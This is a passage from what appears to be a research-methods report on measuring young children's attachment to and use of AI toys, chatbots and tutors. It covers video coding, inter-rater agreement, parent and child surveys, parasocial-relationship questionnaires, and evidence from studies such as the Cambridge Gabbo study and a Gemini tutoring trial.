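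Kahn and colleagues wrote their definitions while studying half of their recordings, then applied them to all of them. Real footage reveals behaviour that nobody expected, but it is safer to write the definitions from pilot recordings and leave those out of the results, so that the definitions aren't tailored to the data they are used to analyse.

Coders can sample the video in two ways. In event sampling, they note every instance of a behaviour. In time sampling, they divide the video into short clips of perhaps ten seconds and mark whether the behaviour occurs in each. A one-minute hug scores 1 in event sampling and about 6 in time sampling, while six quick kisses within one clip score 6 and 1. Event sampling therefore suits brief actions such as kisses, and time sampling suits longer ones such as staying near the toy. With either method, researchers should divide the score by the length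 of play, because a child who leaves after four minutes has had little time to show the behaviour.

Two people should code the video separately, without knowing which condition each child was in. This is possible when the conditions differ only in what the toy says, since the coders can look for hugs with the sound off. When the video shows the condition, such as whether a child is holding a robot dog or a stuffed one, the coders should at least not know what the researchers expect to find.

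### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two coders watch 100 clips and decide whether each shows affection.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 65 |

They agree on 85 clips, so their raw agreement is .85. Some of this is luck. The first coder said yes to 30% of the clips and the second to 25%. If they had said yes at those rates without looking at the video, they would still have agreed on

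.30 × .25 + .70 × .75 = .075 + .525 = .60

of the clips. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

κ = (.85 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .25 / .40 = .625

or about .63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A widely used set of labels calls anything from .61 to .80 "substantial", but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these labels, concedes that they are arbitrary.

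The 15 clips on which the coders disagreed are more useful than the label. If the coders watch them together, they might find that the first coder counts a child pressing the toy to their cheek to listen. They can then tighten the definition and test it on new clips, since they have already discussed the answers for the old ones.

Kappa can be much lower when a behaviour is rare. If the coders still disagreed on 15 clips but both said yes to only 5 and no to 80, raw agreement would still be .85, but chance agreement would rise to .78 and kappa would fall to .32. The lower kappa is partly fair, since the coders agreed on only 5 of the 20 clips in which either saw affection. But it also depends on how chance agreement is defined. One definition in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* assumes that each coder tosses a fair coin, which makes chance agreement .50 and the chance-corrected score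 .70 for both sets of clips. Researchers should therefore publish all four counts along with kappa.

Kahn and colleagues had a second person recode 17.5% of their data, and the two coders' agreement on behaviour was good for a scheme with 22 kinds of behaviour (kappa = .76). However, two coders can agree that a child hugged a robot and both be wrong about why.

### Fourteen children and Gabbo

*Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found only seven earlier studies of AI toys and young children. All seven dated from 2019 to 2022, before chatbots like today's were common. The team therefore ran a small study to observe play in detail. According to the university, they filmed 14 children aged three to five with Gabbo, an AI toy, at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent with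 the help of a drawing activity. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage.

Children hugged and kissed the AI toy Gabbo and told it they loved it. The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) describes how Charlotte, aged five, chatted with it about her family and what made her happy, offered it a couple of kisses, and then said, "Gabbo, I love you." The toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad," Gabbo misheard. It told the child not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested they carry on having fun.

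The researchers worry that the second reply may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant. This criticism of the toy is reasonable, but the reply alone doesn't show how the child took it. To find out, coders would need to record what the child did next, such as repeating the remark, going to a parent or continuing to play.

Gabbo also didn't respond to interruptions and sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to listen. It was poor at pretend play. When offered an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. Some games did work, and *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support* (Restin, 2026) describes Charlotte and the toy counting down together to launch a spaceship. Most of the children liked Gabbo, but some said they hadn't enjoyed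 playing with it because it misunderstood them.

Drawing makes an interview easier for a small child by giving them something to point at, letting them choose what to talk about and making silences less awkward. Charlotte drew Gabbo dancing, which Restin takes as a sign that she really liked it. She may have, but a child might also draw a toy dancing because it had just mentioned dancing. What the child says about a picture is better evidence than the picture, especially at three, when many drawings are hard to recognise. The interviewer should start with "Tell me about your picture", write down the child's exact words and ask the parent not to help. A second drawing, of the child's favourite ordinary toy, would show whether the child talks about Gabbo differently.

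### Eight older children at the University of Washington

Older children were less kind to the same toy. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports on two sessions held in October 2025 with eight children aged 6 to 11. The children played in small groups with Gabbo and with Grem and Grok, two toys from the same company that share its core AI. The researchers collected 262 minutes of video and the conversation logs from the toys' app.

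The children first asked each toy its name, birthday and favourite colour, as they might ask a new classmate. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one, Ivy, hugged it.

The children became frustrated when the toys didn't do what they were told. The toys shut down only at the words "go to sleep", so "go to bed" had no effect, and one boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Children repeated themselves, shouted, and shook or banged the toys. Some deliberately tested the toys' limits. Joon, for example, asked an impossible sum and cheered when the toy couldn't follow it. Children called the toys "ugly", "dumb" and "evil" and joked about throwing one in the ocean, and Joon said repeatedly that he wanted to "kill" Grok. The toys kept responding cheerfully, and Dangol and colleagues think this encouraged the children to go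 further, since being mean had no consequences.

The children also finished comic strips about a toy. In one, the toy gave away a child's secret. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, while Ivy left it alone in the playroom and decided not to tell it any more secrets. These drawings show how children imagine a toy could betray them. They are weak evidence of hostility, because all seven strips began with the toy doing something odd or upsetting.

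Two members of Dangol's team summarised every five minutes of video, labelled what they found in the summaries and settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't choose behaviours in advance or calculate kappa. This approach is sensible for exploring behaviour that nobody has described before, but it can't show how often the children were hostile, or whether someone who hadn't joined the discussion would have labelled the same moments as hostile.

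### What small samples can show and why the groups differed

Fourteen children are enough to show that a reaction happens. A single instance can show that a five-year-old may tell Gabbo they love it, or that the toy may respond badly, and a company testing a toy could act on either finding.

These samples are too small to show how common a reaction is. If 7 of 14 children hugged a toy, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar children who would hug it would run from 23% to 77%. Small studies can also miss less common reactions. If one child in ten has a reaction, there is a 23% chance that none of 14 children will show it, and a 43% chance that none of eight will. The uncertainty in the Washington study is greater than these calculations show because the children played in groups. When one child calls a toy ugly and another joins in, their reactions are not independent.

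It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that children in London love AI toys and children in Seattle hate them. The contrast is also smaller than it first appears, since Ivy hugged a toy in Seattle and several of the London children got frustrated. Three differences between the studies probably explain much of the rest:

- **Age.** The Washington children were older and better able to test a toy with hard sums or notice that it didn't understand teasing. One of them found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". A four-year-old is unlikely to object to that.
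- **Setting.** The younger children played with a parent present. The older ones belonged to a design group, knew the researchers and had the task of saying what they liked and disliked. Finding fault was part of what they were there to do.
- **Group play.** An insult may be a performance for the other children. A child who calls a toy "dumb" to make a friend laugh might talk to it quite nicely alone.

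The two studies differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A better design would have four-year-olds and eight-year-olds play with the same toy in the same room, with half of each age group playing alone and half in pairs. If the eight-year-olds were rude only in pairs, having an audience would explain the rudeness better than age.

### What a hug means

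A child who hugs Gabbo may be pretending the toy is a baby, copying a parent who has just cuddled it, enjoying how soft it is, or turning to it for comfort. Only the last would suggest attachment.

An ordinary soft toy is a useful comparison. Kahn and colleagues counted what children did with each dog:

| Behaviour | Robot dog | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Affection | 294 | 310 |
| Exploring it | 221 | 150 |
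| Wariness or fright | 143 | 1 |
| Rough treatment | 39 | 184 |
| Making it move or speak | 20 | 207 |
| Trying to get a response | 683 | 180 |

The counts add up to slightly more than the published totals, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the largest differences. Children were as affectionate towards a stuffed dog as towards the robot, so a count of hugs is weak evidence of a special bond with a machine. The clearest difference was that they expected a response from the robot more often. They gave it instructions and offered it things, while they threw the stuffed dog about and made it hop.

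The researchers suggest that children were treating the robot somewhat like a live dog. This is plausible, although the two toys differed in more than their electronics. The stuffed dog was softer, which invites hugs, and the robot moved by itself, so children had less need to move it and more to react to. Comparing a talking toy with the same toy with its speech switched off is fairer, but it shows only whether the talking matters, and many children are attached to teddy bears that don't talk.

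Repeated sessions help to separate a lasting bond from excitement about a new toy. In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) put a small humanoid robot called QRIO in a classroom of toddlers for more than five months. The quality of the interaction improved steadily over 27 sessions. QRIO then repeated the same dance for 15 sessions, and the toddlers lost much of their interest. The quality of the interaction improved again in the last three sessions, when QRIO could once more respond to them. If the toddlers had liked QRIO only because it was new, their interest should have faded from the start.

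The classroom also contained a teddy bear and Robby, a toy robot that did nothing. Scientific American reports that the toddlers often handled Robby roughly, but eventually touched QRIO much as they touched one another, mostly on the arms. This suggests that they treated QRIO as a playmate, but it isn't evidence that they would go to it for comfort. The study covered only one classroom, so it's unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. Long studies are rare. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* reviewed 29 studies with infants and toddlers and found only one that watched children with a robot over a long period.

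To detect imitation, researchers have to code the adults' behavior too. Live Science reports that teachers tried to stop the toddlers from poking QRIO in the eye but let them poke Robby. The researchers had told the teachers that poking QRIO was fine. A child who is gentle with a robot may therefore have learned from adults that it needs gentle treatment. In a study of hugs, coders could note whether an adult had hugged the toy or suggested a hug in the previous 30 seconds. If nearly all of a child's hugs follow an adult's hug or suggestion, they reflect the adult's behavior more than the child's feelings about the toy.

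A follow-up question can help identify pretend play. After the session, the adult might show the child a clip of the hug and ask, "What was happening here?" A child who says that Gabbo was the baby and had to go to bed was probably playing. The question should be open, since "Were you pretending?" encourages the child to say yes, and it should wait until after the session so that it doesn't change the play.

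| Possible reason for a hug | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Pretend play | The hug belongs to a story, and the child puts the toy down when the story ends |
| Imitation | The hug comes soon after an adult's hug or suggestion |
| Softness | The child hugs the toy as often with its speech switched off |
| Attachment | Over several weeks, the child looks for this toy when upset |

Even with these checks, no single behaviour can be treated as a measure of attachment, because one behaviour can come from several mental states at once. A child may be pretending that the toy is a baby and also be very attached to it. The same state can also produce opposite behaviour. One child who cares about a toy hugs it, while another shouts at it because it won't listen. A pattern of behaviour is stronger evidence. If a child repeatedly goes to the toy when hurt over the course of a month, without an adult's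 suggestion and with a parent in the room, pretend play and imitation become poor explanations. To observe this, researchers should wait for ordinary bumps and disappointments, not upset children on purpose. How children react to losing the toy is further evidence (see "Study designs that could detect unhealthy dependence").

### Home recordings and usage logs

Children's everyday upsets mostly happen at home, where a child can also return to a toy or forget about it. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes two children, aged five and six, with an AI soft toy. They named it Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed beside their stuffed animals and returned to it throughout the day. Days later, one of them mentioned something she had learned from Gremmy. This is only one family, but an hour in a laboratory is too short to show whether a child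 returns to a toy throughout the day.

A family could film at fixed times, such as after school and before bed, for several weeks. If parents choose when to film, they will mostly record sweet or funny moments. Researchers also need permission from everyone likely to be recorded, including siblings and visitors, and a family should be able to delete a recording before anyone else sees it. Children may act up for the camera, so it is sensible to discard the first few days.

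Usage logs that record only times are less intrusive than a camera, but logs that store what the child says are much more intrusive. Logs can show how often a child starts a conversation and how long it lasts, but they can't record a hug and may be wrong about who is talking. Gabbo confused parents with children, so its logs would attribute some of a parent's words to the child. Common Sense Media found that AI toys switch on when they shouldn't and miss real interactions, and that their automatic "parental insights" into a child's development are often inaccurate. Researchers should compare a few hours of a log with video before relying on it.

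Researchers need to code logs of what children say as carefully as they code video. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged seven to nine designed chatbot versions of their own toys at a summer school. The logs contained 5,405 messages, 2,539 of them from children. About 61% of the children's messages tested the toy, most often by asking who it was or what it knew.

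One of their rules would improve many studies. They counted a mismatch between what a child expected and what the toy did only if the log showed evidence of the expectation, such as an earlier instruction or a later complaint. Otherwise a researcher may see disappointment where the child felt none. Where they could tell, they also separated questions that came from the lesson from the children's own. This was important because teachers had asked the children to test the toys, and for one lesson had made some of the toys give wrong answers. Without knowing this, anyone reading the logs might think the children were unusually suspicious.

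### Software that reads faces

Software that recognises emotions from faces is not yet accurate enough to replace human coders, although coding video by hand is slow. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five models on pictures of children. On posed studio photographs, the models identified the expression correctly 66% to 96% of the time, and four of the five did very well. On a more varied set of photographs, accuracy fell to between 49% and 64%.

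Video of spontaneous expressions was far harder still for the software. Most frames show a neutral face or one that is changing, and children move about. Talking, as children do when they chat to a toy, causes the most errors because it changes the shape of the face more than the emotion does.

Even fairly accurate software would produce many false alarms. Suppose a child is angry in 5% of clips, and the software detects 60% of the angry clips but also flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 clips it would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag 95, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The usual categories, such as anger and happiness, also leave out boredom and frustration, which matter more in a study of toys and tutors. Even when the software labels a smile correctly, the child may be smiling at the toy, a parent or a friend's joke.

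For now, the software might be useful for flagging moments for a person to review, provided that people also check a random sample of the clips it didn't flag. Touch may be easier to automate than facial expressions. Bownds (2007) shows a graph comparing an automatic estimate of how well the toddlers and QRIO were getting on, based only on touch, with the continuous ratings of four human coders. A soft toy with pressure sensors could record every squeeze, even at night when nobody is filming, though it couldn't distinguish a hug from a child rolling onto it in bed.

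## Asking parents and teachers

Parents can see whether a child is hugging a talking toy at bedtime or has just rolled onto it. They also know how often the child asks for the toy, how the child reacts when told no, and whether the excitement has faded since last month. Teachers may never see the toy, but they can compare the child with classmates and will probably notice if the child arrives tired or has stopped playing with friends.

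Adults give better evidence about recent events than about what a child is like in general. For example, "On how many of the last seven nights did your child take the toy to bed?" has a definite answer, whereas "Is your child attached to the toy?" leaves each parent to decide what attachment means. A short evening diary, kept for two or three weeks, also avoids this problem. The parent notes whether the child asked for the AI unprompted, whom or what the child went to when upset, and what happened when the AI was out of reach. Parents need to fill it in on uneventful days too, or memorable incidents such as tantrums will be overrepresented. Teachers should likewise report on one child at a time, unlike the early-years staff in the Cambridge study, who expressed worries about AI toys in general.

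Some facts are easier to get from a parent than from a child. In *I am here for you*, where adolescents read sample chatbot conversations, parents reported whether the adolescent had ever been diagnosed with a condition such as depression, anxiety or autism. Parents can also complete screening questionnaires for problem use (see "Telling dependence from fondness").

### What parents miss

Many of children's conversations with AI are private, and parents can't describe conversations they haven't seen. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2026 for *Talking to machines*. Among those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 22% had chatted with it about their feelings or challenges, and 17% had used it to "hang out together" or chat about their interests.

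Children often don't tell adults when a chatbot shows them something inappropriate. Common Sense Media found that 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had seen something from a chatbot that they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion. Some children may expect disapproval. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, found that only 18% of US parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

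The same survey, which Pew Research Center ran in autumn 2025, asked 1,458 teenagers and their parents whether the teenager used chatbots at all. About 64% of the teenagers said yes, compared with 51% of the parents. Both generations answered at the same time, so growth in chatbot use can't explain the gap. But 18% of parents said no and about three in ten weren't sure, and the result depends heavily on what researchers do with the unsure parents. If they leave them out, the share of parents who say yes becomes

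51 / (51 + 18) = 74%

Parents would then seem to overestimate their teenagers' use by 10 points instead of underestimating it by 13. Researchers should report "not sure" as an answer in its own right.

The totals also don't show how often a parent and teenager in the same family agreed. With 51% of parents and 64% of teenagers saying yes, both could have said yes in anywhere from 15% to 51% of families. To measure agreement, researchers have to match each parent's answer with their child's.

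Younger children show a similar gap. FOSI (2026), the Family Online Safety Institute, surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia. Among parents, 27% said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. Children also reported more online schoolwork than parents did. They have little reason to hide schoolwork, so parents probably don't see much of what happens on a screen. FOSI did not weight the results to match the population, and its funders include TikTok, but the direction of the gap matches Pew's.

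However, parents can also overestimate. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) surveyed families in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Parents put teenagers' use of AI for companionship at 20%, while 5% of teenagers reported it. For personal advice, the figures were 33% and 18%. For finding information, parents guessed too low, at 39% compared with 56%. The chart's wording suggests that these parents were judging "kids and teens" in general, not their own child. News stories about chatbot romances may influence parents' guesses about other people's children more than their reports about their own.

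Researchers therefore can't correct parents' answers by adding a fixed amount. They should ask parents about their own child and a particular kind of use, such as homework or comfort. None of these three surveys compared parents' answers with those of children under 10. Parents of a four-year-old probably hear more of what the child says to a toy, but this is a guess until someone checks it against recordings.

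### A questionnaire designed for media characters

The best-developed parent questionnaire in this field is about children's favourite media characters. Parents mark how strongly they agree with statements about the child and the character. The statements cover several dimensions: attachment (whether the character comforts the child), personification (whether the child thinks the character has thoughts and emotions) and social realism (whether the child believes the character is real). Some versions also cover humanlike needs, such as hunger. The attachment dimension measures something nearer to closeness than to attachment, since a child can find a cartoon tiger comforting without looking for it after a fall.

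Parents' answers follow a fairly stable pattern. For *Parents' Perceptions of Their Children's Parasocial Relationships*, Aguiar, Richards and colleagues (2019) contacted 156 parents who had taken part in earlier studies three years before. The children were now roughly six to eight years old, and some had new favourites. The earlier dimensions appeared again, with attachment and personification forming a single group. A new dimension, the character's qualities, also appeared, and the researchers compare this to changes in children's real friendships. These results are good evidence that parents think about these relationships consistently, though children might think about them differently.

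Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed Surveys* describes how a team at Georgetown University interviewed children about their favourite characters and surveyed parents on the same subject. In 2016, researchers compared the two kinds of report. Parents' and children's answers each formed three similar groups, but children's answers linked attachment with friendship, while parents' answers linked it with personification.

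Only about a third of the parents and children reported on the same favourite character. This figure doesn't measure whether they agreed on how strongly the child felt. In the other two-thirds of families, a parent might have been describing a child's love of one character while the child was describing another, so their scores could differ even if both were accurate. In each set of answers, the three groups accounted for about 60% of the variation. This figure measures how well the groups summarised the parents' or the children's answers separately, not how often parents and children agreed.

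If a family has one talking bear, parent and child will probably have the same toy in mind when they answer questions about it. With companion chatbots they may be thinking of different characters, because a child may talk to dozens and the parent may know of only one. Researchers should first ask the child to name a character and then, with the child's permission, ask the parent about that character.

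### Fifty-eight families with voice assistants

Hoffman, Owen and Calvert (2021), in *Parent reports of children's parasocial relationships with conversational agents*, applied this approach to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. Of the 92 parents who answered an online survey, 70 qualified because they had a voice assistant. The main analysis covered 58 children aged 3 to 10, with an average age of about five and a half. Parents' answers fell into three groups: attachment, personification and social realism.

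The factor analysis that produced these groups starts from the correlation between every pair of statements, and 58 families are too few to estimate those correlations well. Suppose that two statements correlate at .30. With 58 parents, the 95% confidence interval runs from .05 to .52, so the statements might be almost unrelated or quite closely related. With 300 parents, it would run from .19 to .40. A questionnaire with 15 statements has

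15 × 14 / 2 = 105

such correlations. Even if none of the statements were really related, about five of the 105 correlations would look statistically significant by chance. A factor analysis can turn accidents like these into a group of statements that another sample would not produce.

Hoffman and colleagues used exploratory factor analysis to look for groups of related questions, and confirmatory factor analysis to check whether a proposed set of groups fit the answers. This check is most convincing with new families, but both analyses drew on the same 58. Either the researchers checked the groups against the same answers that had suggested them, or they split the families and had even fewer for each analysis.

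The wide age range is another difficulty. If younger children both find Alexa more comforting and are more likely to think it has feelings, the two kinds of statement will correlate across the whole sample even if they are unrelated among children of the same age. Researchers could check this by analysing each age group separately, but 58 families are too few.

The three groups resemble those that earlier researchers found for media characters, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone and are a sensible starting point for a new scale. A study of a few hundred families, with half of them held back for the confirmatory analysis, would test the groups much better.

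Hoffman and colleagues also found a two-way relation between how much children talked to the assistant and how strong their emotional ties to it were. A single survey can't show which came first. Each parent reported both, and a parent who listens closely to a child's chats with Alexa may notice more talking and more affection. The researchers conclude that children develop close emotional ties with artificial beings, which may well be true, but the survey shows only that parents think so.

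### When parents like the device

A parent's opinion of a product can influence what they report about their child. For *Key Takeaways from Our 2024 Pulse Survey on Voice Assistants & GenAI*, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed parents of 3- to 12-year-olds. Many parents agreed that a voice assistant made their child feel comfortable, and nearly half thought their child believed the assistant had thoughts and emotions. Parents who reported stronger signs of a relationship between child and device also thought the devices were more effective teachers.

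Children may learn more from a device they feel close to. A simpler explanation is that parents who like Alexa may answer every question about it favourably, including whether it comforts the child and whether it teaches well. Parents in this survey were positive, as 61% thought that voice assistants improved their child's ability to connect with others. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test what the child learned or ask a second adult about the relationship. They could also ask parents how much they like the device and adjust for that in the analysis.

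Parents' reports of what they hear a child say are easier to trust than their reports of what the child believes. In the same survey, 71% of parents of 3- to 5-year-olds said their child often or always said "please" or "thank you" to a voice assistant, compared with 63% of parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Parents can hear these words, although they may also have taught the child to say them. But parents have to infer whether the child thinks Alexa has feelings. Even so, they reported stronger beliefs of this kind in younger children, and when Flanagan and colleagues questioned children directly, the younger ones also credited machines with more of a mind. The agreement between two different methods makes the age difference more believable.

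### Is an AI that answers back parasocial?

Even a well-tested questionnaire may contain the wrong questions about AI. Blake, Carter and Velloso raised this problem for parasocial measures as a whole in a 2025 conference paper, *Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?* The difficulty starts with the idea of a "parasocial" relationship, which Horton and Wohl introduced in 1956 to describe how audiences come to feel they know a performer who can't respond to them.

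Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that researchers should stop using the word "parasocial" for any relationship with a conversational agent, including voice assistants, AI companions and some social robots. Banks compares these relationships with Horton and Wohl's criteria. A parasocial relationship with a television character is one-sided, and the performer controls the programme. The viewer can't change the character, and can switch off without effort or obligation. In a conversation with an AI, each turn depends on the one before, and a child helps to decide where the chat goes. Many AI products adapt to their users, and some people work hard at their relationship with an AI and feel responsible for it.

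Banks uses a minimal definition of reciprocity, in which each side's behaviour depends on the other's, to answer the objection that an AI only simulates give and take. This definition doesn't require feelings, intentions or equality. Banks points out that a child and a parent are far from equal, and that people have social relationships with dogs without knowing what dogs think.

Liu's (2025) review of research on people and AI, *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, supports part of this argument. It found that researchers tend to confuse parasocial interaction with reciprocity when a technology is more interactive. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, call children's spoken exchanges with voice assistants "parasocial interactions", although a child who asks Alexa for a song and gets one has had an actual interaction. The number of such exchanges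 measures how much children use the assistant rather than an imagined relationship with it.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the word. The child and the AI talk to each other, but the AI may not care about the child. Brookings notes that although these interactions are no longer one-sided, an AI doesn't bring needs and vulnerabilities of its own or have feelings that a child can hurt. In this respect, a child who loves a talking bear is more like a fan than a friend. Banks's definition of reciprocity is also so broad that an automated telephone menu would arguably meet it, since the caller and the menu respond to each other in turn.

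The argument for dropping the word "parasocial" is weaker for small children than for adults. Critics say that relationships with AI resemble parasocial ones because they depend on the fiction that the machine has thoughts and feelings. Banks replies that people who are close to an AI know it is a machine. That is true of many adults, but a four-year-old may not know it, and surveys of adults can't establish what the child believes.

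The word is also useful for making comparisons. Griffin and Powell (2025), in *‘Alexa, what do you mean to me?’*, keep it in their model of how relationships with smart speakers form. If researchers use the same ideas for television and AI, they can compare a child's tie to Alexa with their tie to a cartoon character.

Banks's point about conversation matters more for measurement, because a questionnaire that treats an AI like a television character will miss what the AI does in return. Researchers can write better questions without settling the argument over the word "parasocial." They can ask separately how close the child feels, whether the child thinks the AI feels the same, and how the AI responds.

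### Questions that need to change

The table shows how a researcher might adapt typical questions about media characters. Nobody has yet validated the replacements.

| The old question: does the child... | Difficulty with an AI | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Find the character comforting? | It doesn't show whether the child seeks comfort from the AI | "The last three times your child was upset, whom or what did they go to first?" |
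| Think the character has thoughts and emotions? | The parent has to guess | Ask the child, and ask the parent to write down anything the child has said about it |
| Believe the character is real? | A talking toy is a real object and really answers | "Does your child think it is alive? Does your child think a person is speaking through it?" |
| Think the character has needs? | The AI may really need something, such as charging | "Does your child worry that it is hungry or lonely when it is switched off?" |
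| Talk to the character? | The AI may start or prolong the conversation | "Who usually starts the conversation, and who ends it?" |
| Think of the character as a friend? | The AI may have another role | "Who or what is it in your child's games?" |

The question about needs shows how an old item can mislead. In the family Brookings describes, the AI soft toy ran out of battery and told a five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house. If his parents agreed that he thought the toy had needs, they would be right, but he would also be right, because the toy did need charging.

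The question about friendship matters more as children get older. In *How do teens really use AI companions?*, Blake, Velloso and Carter analysed 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's online community and identified seven types of character that teenagers created and discussed. Some were sources of comfort, but others were tricksters, troubled figures, copies of the teenagers themselves or stand-ins for real people, such as an "annoying sister". A teenager might spend hours arguing with a chatbot version of a sister and still score low on every question about friendship. The posts came from enthusiasts, so they can't show how common each type is, but a scale limited to friendly characters would leave some out. Blake and colleagues also want researchers to stop relying on adults' accounts of children's AI use.

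An AI questionnaire also needs questions that would make no sense for television, such as whether the child expects the AI to remember yesterday's conversation and what the child does when it misunderstands. But researchers should keep a few of the old questions word for word so that they can still compare AI with media characters, which is one of the best reasons to use the questionnaire.

### Combining reports that disagree

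Suppose Nadia, aged nine, uses a chatbot on a tablet. A researcher asks Nadia, her father and her teacher about the same school week.

| | Nadia | Father | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she talk to the chatbot when upset? | "Yes, most nights" | "No" | "Don't know" |
| Was the tablet in her bed after lights out? | "No" | "Yes, on four nights" | "Don't know" |
| Was she sleepy in lessons? | "No" | "Don't know" | "Yes, on three days" |

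Averaging the answers to the first question would give "sometimes", an answer nobody gave. It would be better to decide before the study who can best answer each question. Nadia knows what she tells the chatbot, her father checks her room at night and her teacher sees her in class. Together, their answers suggest that she talks to a chatbot in bed when she is upset and is tired at school. They don't show that the chatbot is keeping her awake, since whatever upsets her might do that by itself. The next thing to check would be a log of when she used the chatbot.

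Before treating a disagreement as a finding, the researcher should check that everyone was describing the same AI and the same period. Nadia's father might have been thinking of the voice assistant in the kitchen. The researcher should also keep "don't know" separate from "no" and publish each person's answers alongside any combined result. If Nadia's answer would surprise her father, that is useful information about how private her conversations are, but the researcher shouldn't reveal her answer to him just to resolve the difference. The exception is when a child is at serious risk, and the researcher should tell families this before the study starts.

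When a study needs a single yes or no for each child, researchers can count a yes from either the parent or the child, or require a yes from both. Suppose that 20 of 100 children turn to an AI when upset. Parents notice this in half of those 20 children and wrongly report it for 10% of the others. Of the children who do it, 70% say so, and 20% of the others say yes by mistake. If parents' mistakes are unrelated to children's, the results would be roughly as follows.

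| Who has to say yes | Real cases found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10 | 8 |
| Child | 14 | 16 |
| Either | 17 | 22 |
| Both | 7 | 2 |

Accepting a yes from either person finds most of the real cases, but more than half of the children it picks out are false alarms, which is acceptable for deciding whom to interview next. Requiring both to say yes produces few false alarms but misses 13 of the 20 real cases, so it would badly underestimate how common the behaviour is. In real families, parent and child often make the same mistakes, for example because both have forgotten the same evening. A second informant will then add less than in these figures.

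## What studies of AI tutors measure and miss

A child who finishes maths homework in half the usual time and gets most of it right will probably tell a parent that the AI tutor is great. The child may like it because it explains things well, takes less effort than a textbook or gives away the answers. Whatever the reason, the child might choose the same happy face on a rating scale, and the parent's report would be equally favourable.

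Pupils' homework can even improve while they learn less. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research on 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. AI raised their homework scores by 18% and cut the time they spent on homework by 30%, but their exam scores fell by 20%. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the researchers tracked the pupils for 30 months and traced both the homework gains and the exam losses to the same behaviour. The research covered AI use in general, so the figures don't apply to every tutor, but they do show that high homework marks and quick work are poor evidence that a tutor teaches.

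Researchers can test what a child likes about a tutor by offering two versions of it, one that gives answers on request and one that gives only hints. If the child loses interest once the answers are gone, the answers were probably what the child liked. If the child likes the hints just as much and does better alone afterwards, good teaching is the more likely explanation. The problems should be hard enough to take effort even with hints, because otherwise the child may just like having an easy task.

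### Five things to keep apart

| What to measure | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | The child likes working with the tutor | Ratings; a choice between the tutor and another activity |
| Persistence | The child keeps trying when a problem is hard | Time and attempts before giving up |
| Help-seeking | The child asks for help when stuck | Share of mistakes that lead to a request, and what the child requests |
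| Confidence | The child expects to do well alone | Predicted score compared with actual score |
| Reliance | The child leaves the tutor to do work that the child is supposed to learn | Requests for answers; the fall in scores without the tutor |

Measures of help-seeking, confidence and reliance can easily lead to different conclusions. A child who never asks for help may be persistent or too embarrassed to ask. A child who predicts 9 correct answers out of 10 and gets 5 is overconfident, while one who predicts 4 and gets 8 may keep asking for help they don't need. Reliance is also narrower than dependence, since a child who lets a tutor do all the long division may be able to stop without any trouble.

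### Google's tutor in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that leads pupils towards an answer with questions and hints. The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 and over at 12 schools. Researchers randomly assigned half of the maths classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and teachers planned the lessons and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had their usual lessons.

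An outside firm tested both groups before and after the trial. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Grade 8 classes with Gemini did about 0.35 standard deviations better than those without it, but grade 7 classes with Gemini did slightly worse (−0.08). The trial tested Gemini together with the new style of lesson, so it cannot show how much the chatbot contributed.

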